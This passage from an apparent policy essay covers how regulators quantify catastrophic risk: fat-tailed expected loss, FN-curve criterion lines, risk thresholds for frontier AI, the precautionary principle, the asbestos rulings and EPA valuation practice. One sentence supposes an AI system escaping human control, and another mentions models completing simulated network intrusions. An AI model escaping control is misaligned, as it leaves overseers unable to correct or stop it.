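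William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem is correct but seldom applies. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he argued that it requires strong risk aversion, a very fat tail, and a society that can't learn about the danger and act in time. The table illustrates the first condition. If η is 1 instead of 2, the same fat-tailed probabilities give an expected loss of about 0.03, and adding more rows hardly changes it. Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, because it implies, contrary to how people plainly behave, that they would sacrifice nearly everything to escape a vanishingly small chance of ruin.

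The condition about learning is the one most likely to hold for AI. The climate warms over decades, which gives people time to change course, while an AI system that escaped control might leave them very little. But the loss has a limit if a government counts only its living citizens. At the $14.1 million that HHS uses for a life, the deaths of 330 million Americans come to about $4.7 quadrillion, and the expected loss can't exceed that, whatever the shape of the tail.

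This removes the infinity, but the answer still depends heavily on the worst outcome and its probability, as Weitzman had pointed out. An agency that reports a single expected loss for such a risk should therefore also report how much of that loss comes from outcomes nobody has observed.

### FN-curves

An expected loss also doesn't show whether people die in many separate accidents or together in one. Engineers who assess dams, tunnels and chemical plants use FN-curves to show the difference. For each number N, the curve gives F, the expected number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a criterion line on the same graph and reject any system whose curve rises above it.

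Suppose a chemical plant has 0.05 accidents a year that kill one person, 0.004 that kill ten and 0.0005 that kill a hundred. One possible criterion line allows 0.1 ÷ N accidents a year that kill N people, and a stricter one allows 0.1 ÷ N².

| Deaths, N | Accidents a year killing N or more | Limit of 0.1 ÷ N | Limit of 0.1 ÷ N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0545 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
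| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The plant passes under the first line and fails under the second. The first line allows an accident with 100 deaths to happen a hundredth as often as an accident with one death, so both kinds of accident cause the same number of deaths on average. The second allows it only a ten-thousandth as often, which treats one accident with 100 deaths as equally bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

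In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Høj calculates the monetary values such lines imply. If a single death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, a line based on N² implies a value of 700 million francs for each death in a 100-death accident. A line based on N³ implies a total of 7,000 trillion francs for a 1,000-death accident, about 70 times the world's annual output. Regulators who choose a steep line may not realize they are placing such values on lives.

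Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to the lines themselves, however steep they are. They argue that criterion lines can give unreasonable conclusions, and that they are inconsistent. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restates their proof of the inconsistency with two systems:

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people.
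- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100.

The criterion line allows a system 1 ÷ N accidents a year that kill N or more people. System 1 just meets it, with 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people, and so does system 2, with 0.01 a year that kill 100. The limit for the two together should be 2 ÷ N, since each could use up the original limit. The pair has 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, against a combined limit of 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. A consistent method would find the pair just tolerable, as it found each system, but the pair never uses more than 55% of what the line allows.

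A company could exploit this by buying both systems and having them assessed together. It could then let every accident become 82% more frequent and still pass, though neither system would have passed alone. Expected deaths would rise from 2 to about 3.6 a year.

The inconsistency arises because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. Høj gives another example. One system has a curve that touches the line at a single point, and it causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Another has a curve that touches the same line at every number of deaths up to 1,000, and it causes an average of 0.075. The method rates them as equally acceptable, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

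### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with expected disutility, or average harm. A regulator decides how bad an accident with N deaths is, multiplies that by how often such accidents happen, and adds up the results for all values of N. If harm is the number of deaths, systems 1 and 2 each score 1, for a total of 2. A regulator who thinks large accidents are worse than their death counts suggest could measure harm as N to the power of 1.1, which makes one accident with 100 deaths as bad as 158 accidents with one death each. The systems then score 1.26 and 1.58, for a total of 2.84. The total is the same whether the regulator assesses the systems separately or as a pair.

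This method permits catastrophe aversion but requires the regulator to state how much. The best reason for some aversion is that large accidents have further effects. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, or kill so many of a town's doctors and teachers that the survivors suffer for years. It may also frighten people away from a technology that is safer than the alternatives. Høj recommends estimating such effects directly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope of a line.

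Aversion to large accidents for their own sake is harder to defend because it can conflict with fairness, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney pointed out in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a dangerous repair needs two workers. Under one plan, a particular worker will certainly die and the other will live. Under another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans cause one death on average, and most people would find the second fairer. But the second has a 25% chance of killing both, so someone who wanted above all to avoid multiple deaths would choose the first.

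Extinction is a special case. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, since the remaining 1% could rebuild. Anyone who agrees should count a large extra harm if nobody survives. Raising the number of deaths to a higher power is a poor way to do that, because it also inflates the harm of a train crash.

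### Numerical limits for frontier AI

These problems now matter for AI because many people want numerical limits on its risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published thresholds that would trigger extra precautions, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Nearly all are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance because the framework left the acceptable level of risk implicit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

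In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for setting limits directly on risk. A risk threshold might require, for example, that a model not raise the annual chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. One of their arguments is that risk thresholds make it easier to treat different harms consistently, because the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, while two capability thresholds may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Committing to a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

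The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) agrees and gives an example of a tolerable risk, which is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

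Aviation is far stricter. American regulators require any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. But an AI system has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. If one in a billion conversations went catastrophically wrong, a chatbot that handled a billion conversations a day would cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

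Limits from nuclear power cause a different problem because they protect individuals, and few people live near any one plant. British regulators cap the annual risk from nuclear plants at 1 in 10,000 per person and treat anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, the same levels HSE uses for the public. In an extinction, everyone bears the same risk at the same time. A 1 in a million annual chance of extinction would look broadly acceptable for each person, yet it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, and a 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000.

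A regulator could turn to limits for large accidents instead, but those vary widely. The survey that Koessler and her colleagues cite found that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Even the most lenient of these limits becomes about 1 in 8 trillion a year for 8 billion deaths, if the allowed frequency halves each time the number of deaths doubles. Nobody could show that any technology meets that limit, and the risk from asteroids surely exceeds it.

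The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit with a clearer basis. According to the journalist Koch, he suggests that people might accept an extinction risk from AI of 1 in 100 million, about the same as from an asteroid, and notes that some chief executives put the actual risk nearer 1 in 10. The executives probably don't mean the risk in a single year, but the gap is vast either way. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

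If Russell's limit is annual, lowering the risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million would save about 30 American lives a year on average, worth roughly $420 million at the HHS value. If that reduction cost $5 billion a year, the limit would require it, but it would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only those lives. Someone could still defend the limit by counting other countries or future generations, or by adding Parfit's extra harm. The comparison with asteroids doesn't justify the limit by itself, since people tolerate the asteroid risk mainly because deflecting asteroids is difficult.

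A regulator also has to decide whether a limit covers one model or all of them, since small risks from many models add up. The American space industry used to limit the risk from each of three dangers during a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI regulators could similarly set a total risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, though developers would argue over their shares.

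### A common measure of expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AI companies' separate thresholds with common minimum ones. It starts with cyberattacks, which the companies treat differently. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the additional harm expected, while Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

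Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm AI adds through each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. This is close to what Evans and Verlander recommend, because the results can be added across attacks and companies. On their central assumptions, a company whose model can carry out a whole network intrusion would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs for illustration, and the result scales with an estimate of global cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

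Their proposed trigger doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at all, under fixed test conditions. No model did this before 2026. That April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number, so they list the missing evidence.

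They also warn that their $1 billion is an annual total, while California's is for a single incident. A $10 billion attack with a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year adds only $200 million to the expected annual total, even though the statute was written for such attacks. To account for them, a regulator should look at the full range of possible losses as well as the average.

### Irreversible harm and the case for precaution

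When probabilities are this uncertain, some people would stop relying on them. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing action against harm that may be irreversible. They claim only that nobody can rule out extinction, not that it is likely.

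The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, since regulation creates risks too. Banning an AI system that might cause a disaster could deprive patients of a cure, so a strict reading would prohibit both the system and the ban. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually considering only one of the risks.

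Sunstein defended an anti-catastrophe principle for the worst dangers. If regulators can't assign probabilities to several terrible outcomes, they may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. They should still consider what the policy costs and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he added that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open until people know more, much as investors pay for an option to buy shares later.

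An invented example shows what that option is worth. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring $30 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of $2 trillion in harm. Once the weights are released, anyone can copy them, so the developer can't take them back. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the net benefit is $10 billion and an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the release. Waiting a year for more testing would lower the benefits to $25 billion. If the tests were certain to reveal a dangerous model, waiting would be worth $24.75 billion on average, because the developer would release the weights only if they were safe. If the tests would catch only a tenth of dangerous models, waiting would be worth about $7 billion, which is less than releasing now. Waiting is better if the tests would catch more than about a quarter of dangerous models.

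The case for waiting would be much weaker if the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, since it could then learn from a limited release. But delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Sunstein recognises that there may be irreversible losses on both sides.

Critics of maximin think it gives too much weight to the worst case. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job. The philosopher Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, argued that one can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause. A halt to AI research, for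 example, might leave people without a defence against a pandemic or hand the technology to a dictator.

Harsanyi's example is less damaging than it looks, because people know roughly how likely a plane crash is, and Sunstein would reserve maximin for cases where they don't. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, adds two more conditions, borrowed from John Rawls. The people deciding must care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Extinction is clearly such an outcome, but it is doubtful that AI meets the condition about gains, since people who are ill care a great deal about the cures it might bring. Maximin is therefore more persuasive against a reckless release that brings a small commercial advantage than against AI research in general.

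Other methods fall between maximin and a single expected value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions robust decision making, which climate planners use to test each option against many possible futures and find one that does acceptably in most of them. It notes that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms.

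### Who has to prove what?

Precaution usually means that developers have to prove a system safe before releasing it. Russell wants developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a fixed limit. Putting the burden on developers makes practical sense because they have the model, the test results and the money to run more tests.

But whether a burden of proof is reasonable depends on the standard it sets. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 100 million uses, a developer would need about 300 million uses without a failure. That is possible for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but not for an annual risk of extinction, since nobody can observe 300 million years. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by working out how individual parts could fail and combining the probabilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends similar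 methods for AI, but reported in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a way to give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities is safe. Until someone does, a legal duty to prove a risk of 1 in 100 million would amount to a ban, and legislators who want a ban should argue for it explicitly.

A more workable duty would depend on whether the developer can undo the decision. Before publishing weights, the developer would have to show that its tests could catch a large share of dangerous models, which a regulator could check by giving it some models with hidden dangers to test. Before opening a service to a few thousand monitored users, it would mainly have to show that it could shut the service down in time.

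## What happens when governments demand consistency?

American judges, White House officials and British inspectors have all tried to make regulators treat comparable deaths alike. The results have depended heavily on what each had the power to change. For instance, a court can strike down a rule that costs too much per life saved, but it can't write a cheaper one that nobody proposed.

### The asbestos ban

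In 1989 EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos, in stages. It expected to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the resulting decision, the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), overturned most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act then told EPA to choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately, and the judges thought the agency had largely ignored costs. They cited these forecasts:

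| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

The judges also compared asbestos with other dangers, noting that EPA regularly rejected rules that would save more lives for less money. In a footnote they added that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same thirteen years. That was more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save, at a cost of a quarter of a billion dollars. EPA replied that those bans would save more lives after 2000, when its calculations stopped. The judges refused to let uncounted lives justify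 unlimited costs, since EPA could have counted them.

The judges objected to more than the ban's cost. EPA had not worked out what milder measures would achieve, and it had adopted a new way of estimating exposure after the public hearings closed. It had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes, which led the judges to reject the most valuable part of the ban, covering brakes and similar products. Those products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA hoped to prevent, and banning them had a low cost per life saved. On those figures alone, the judges would have been "tempted to uphold" the agency. But engineers working for EPA had left open whether older cars, designed for asbestos brakes, would stop safely with other kinds. The judges wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

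That principle is sound, and EPA should have studied the brakes. But the ruling removed a cheap and useful ban along with some very expensive ones. The judges invited EPA to try again and hinted that a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars could survive if the agency did the missing work, but EPA never reissued the ban. According to Rothschild (2024), it never again used that authority to prohibit a chemical already on the market, and some of its staff blamed the law's cost-benefit requirement. It is hard to tell how many people died as a result, because carmakers were already giving up asbestos.

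Since Congress rewrote the law in 2016, EPA has had to decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. Under the new law, it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) values the cancers that the ban would prevent at about $3,000 a year, with a 7% discount rate. The main cost, converting eight chlorine plants, is $34 million to $43 million a year at the same rate, over 11,000 times the value of the prevented cancers. At a 3% rate, the plants might save money because the newer equipment uses less electricity.

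The 1991 judges would surely have objected to those figures, but the figures are incomplete. EPA had too little information to estimate the cancers from several uses, and it put no dollar value on other lung diseases. It also expected cleaner air from power stations to be worth millions of dollars a year. Most of the asbestos rule's measurable benefit may therefore come from cleaner air rather than from reduced asbestos exposure.

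The Trump administration planned to rewrite the ban, then told the court in July 2025 that it would not. On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed every remaining challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). The Fifth Circuit held that the chemical industry, the steelworkers' union and the health groups had not properly shown that the rule harmed them, so it never considered whether the rule was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the Act to outlast an appeal. The ban's survival is weak evidence of how the court would treat a similar rule. Two months earlier, the court had struck down EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

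### Review by the budget office

Since 1981, American agencies have had to send their major rules to OMB with an analysis of costs and benefits, and OMB can send a rule back. The analyses are cheap. EPA reviewed 15 of its early ones and found that they cost an average of $685,000 each, about 0.1% of the minimum five-year cost of a major rule. But the statutes allowed the agency to make full use of the results in only 6 of the 15 cases.

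OMB made its most ambitious argument in 1992. OSHA wanted to limit air pollutants on building sites, farms and docks, and expected the rule to save 8 to 13 lives a year at a cost of $163 million. James MacRae, the acting head of OMB's review office, suspended the review, arguing that the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. He reasoned that employers would recover the cost through lower wages and fewer jobs, and that poorer people die younger. At one extra death for every $7.5 million, the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year.

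A regulator who counts every death should include those its own rules cause. But the estimate of one death for every $7.5 million was flawed because it relied on the link between income and death rates, and some of that link exists because illness makes people poor. Broughel and Viscusi later estimated one death for every $99.3 million. At that rate, even after adjusting for inflation, the rule would cause about three deaths a year, fewer than it would prevent. OMB resumed its review after an outcry in Congress.

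OMB mostly reacts to what agencies propose, so it can more easily weaken a strict rule than create a missing one. But when John Graham ran the review office, he sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting new action. In 2001 he urged regulators to finish a rule on labelling trans fats in food and to encourage employers to keep defibrillators. These letters used the equal-marginal rule to call for more action, a use that its critics say economists forget.

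Breyer proposed a stronger remedy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies carry out those laws using very cautious assumptions, and those assumptions alarm the public further. His remedy was a small corps of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress who understood both science and administration. They would compare risks across the government, set priorities and try to move resources to where they would save more lives. Breyer thought that prestige and some insulation from politics would let them resist public panic.

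Congress never created the group. It could have helped with one cause of inconsistency, the shortage of officials who work across several fields, but it would still have needed Congress to change the statutes or move the money. Setting priorities also takes more than expertise. Toxicologists can estimate how many workers a solvent will kill, but they have no special authority on whether a worker's consent to the danger should matter. Experts who settled such questions out of public view might produce a very consistent policy that voters had good reason to reject.

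### Britain's deliberate differences

Britain came closer to a single system. HSE applies one framework to factories, farms and offshore platforms, and for years it also applied it to railways and nuclear plants. The framework includes the caps on individual risk described earlier. Below the caps, a company must reduce a risk unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

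Companies therefore have to spend more than the benefit is worth. In the 1980s, HSE told an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant that costs could reasonably reach three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two when the risk was low and ten when it was high.

HSE's factor of three for workers would reverse the result for the asbestos gasket ban. The ban fails an ordinary cost-benefit test at $5 million per statistical life, the value that American wages then implied. With that factor, the limit would be $15 million, and the bans on gaskets and paper products would pass. The bans on pipe and shingles would fail at either limit. American law in 1991 required the regulator to show that nothing milder would do, whereas the British test requires the company to show that a precaution costs far too much.

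An economist can fairly complain that the factor of three breaks the equal-marginal rule, since factories have to spend up to $15 million per life saved when a roads agency might stop at $5 million. HSE has to defend the factor partly on grounds of responsibility, since the company creates the danger, profits from it and usually produces the estimates. The extra weight also guards against companies that underestimate their own risks. Britain's rate of fatal accidents at work is among the lowest in Europe, which is weak evidence that HSE's current framework saves lives because the rate was falling long before HSE wrote it. However, anyone can read the reasons for the differences in treatment and challenge them.

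### How EPA stopped valuing cleaner air

A common measure also has to last through changes of government. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, as part of a rule on pollution from new gas turbines. EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert. The agency also questioned how much people gain from cleaner air in places that already meet national standards. It promised to keep reporting tons of emissions until it trusted its models enough to put a dollar value on their effects.

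The analysis still gives costs in dollars. Stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. Looser limits on certain large, efficient turbines would save $53 million to $106 million by lowering fuel bills. Companies would therefore save a net $34 million to $87 million. Over the same years, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, could fall by about 765 tons or rise by about 220 tons. Readers can't compare the savings with the change in emissions, because one is in dollars and the other in tons.

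The sums here are small, and valuing the pollution might not have changed the decision. The same practice could matter much more for a rule on coal plants or for the national particle standard, which EPA had expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute, answers EPA's arguments point by point. Several scientific panels had reviewed and supported EPA's methods, and its software already produced ranges as well as single figures. The national standards are policy judgements about an adequate margin of safety, and most experts think particles also kill people at levels below those standards. The institute also notes that costs are uncertain, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply, yet EPA gave that uncertainty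 only a few lines and went on reporting costs in dollars. Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law in *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* that the valuations had helped the public understand the value of the agency's actions.

EPA is right that a national average per ton can mislead, and that a single number can look more certain than it is. Those are reasons to publish a wide range, as the agency did for the savings on turbines, but not to value only one side. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped its higher value for children's lives, partly because other agencies used a single value for everyone. The commission was appealing to consistency to lower a benefit just after EPA had abandoned the common measure where it produced some of the largest benefits in federal regulation. EPA's change would also weaken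 its 2024 case for the asbestos ban, because part of the value of cleaner electricity comes from reducing fine particles.

### Levelling down

A government can make two rules consistent by strengthening the weaker one or weakening the stricter one. Weakening the stricter rule is levelling down, a problem familiar from philosophical debates about equality. Derek Parfit pointed out that blinding everyone who can see would make people equal in one respect but benefit nobody.

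Suppose one AI rule requires a suicide safeguard for chatbots, and another requires tests for AI agents that control medical equipment. Each would cost $20 million and save five people a year, or $4 million per life saved. If only the chatbot rule exists, five people are saved, and victims of the two products get unequal protection. Adding the medical rule would save ten people, while repealing the chatbot rule would save none. Either change would end the inconsistency, so the reason to prefer saving ten people has to come from the value of their lives, not from consistency.

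The same value sometimes supports weakening a rule. Dropping the asbestos shingle ban was defensible because the ban would have cost $72 million or more per life saved, and dropping it would have been just as defensible if every other agency had spent money equally badly. Complaints about inconsistency are dangerous because they put pressure on existing rules. The Fifth Circuit could vacate a ban on asbestos pipe, but it could not order anyone to regulate toothpicks. Companies will also pay lawyers to attack a strict rule that affects them, while the people a missing rule would save don't know that it would save them.

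### The second best

Strengthening the weaker rule can also do harm. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) showed that when a government can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may make things worse.

Suppose people can talk about their troubles to three kinds of AI. Companion chatbots have strict safeguards and cause 0.1 deaths a year per million users. General assistants face looser rules and cause 0.2. Models that people download and run at home have no safeguards and cause 1, and regulators cannot control them. A legislator notices that the rules for assistants are looser than those for companion chatbots and applies the strict rules to both. This halves the death rate among assistant users, but 10 million of them switch to downloaded models because the restrictions annoy them.

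| Product | Deaths a year at first | After strict rules for assistants | If strict rules could reach all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 10 million users × 0.1 = 1 | 10 million × 0.1 = 1 | 10 million × 0.1 = 1 |
| General assistants | 50 million × 0.2 = 10 | 40 million × 0.1 = 4 | 50 million × 0.1 = 5 |
| Downloaded models | 2 million × 1 = 2 | 12 million × 1 = 12 | 2 million × 0.1 = 0.2 |
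| Total | 13 | 17 | 6.2 |

Complete consistency would save the most lives, but partial consistency would lead to four more deaths than the original inconsistent rules. The stricter rules would instead save lives if fewer than about one in nine of the assistants' users switched to something else.

The judges in the asbestos case had noticed a problem of this kind. EPA wanted to remove asbestos from replacement brakes at a time when the government did not regulate the safety of asbestos-free brakes. The agency expected the highway safety regulator to start doing so soon. If the new brakes had been less safe, the rule would have given mechanics cleaner air while putting drivers and pedestrians at greater risk.

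Lipsey and Lancaster's result applies when the harms interact, usually because people can switch from one product to another, so it doesn't justify leaving every inconsistency alone. Requiring better tests for an agent that sets drug pumps won't lead anyone to use an unsafe chatbot instead, but it might lead a hospital to go back to having tired nurses set the pumps. A regulator should look for the likely substitute and estimate how dangerous it is before making two rules match.

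### Does AI catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Regulating one harm can also draw attention away from others. Some critics worry that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and false information. If so, a campaign to give future disasters their proper weight could leave present victims with less protection.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks concerned them.

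People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, and at least weak evidence against Kelman's worry that any ordinary misfortune looks trivial next to a disaster.

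The experiments can't show what happens to budgets or legislative time, which could shift even if public concern stayed the same. A survey respondent can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring, but a committee with ten hours of hearings left in the session can't spend all ten on each. Similarly, an agency that moves five of its twenty investigators to frontier models has five fewer to look into chatbots. Participants also saw a few headlines once, whereas legislators hear from the same lobbyists and campaigners for years.

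California passed laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in the same session, and concern about AI may have helped both. This is limited evidence that legislators can address both kinds of harm at once. But we can't tell from one session which other bills ran out of time, or whether the state will have enough staff to enforce both laws. To find out, researchers would have to track hearing hours, staff and enforcement budgets in several legislatures before and after each one took up catastrophic risk.
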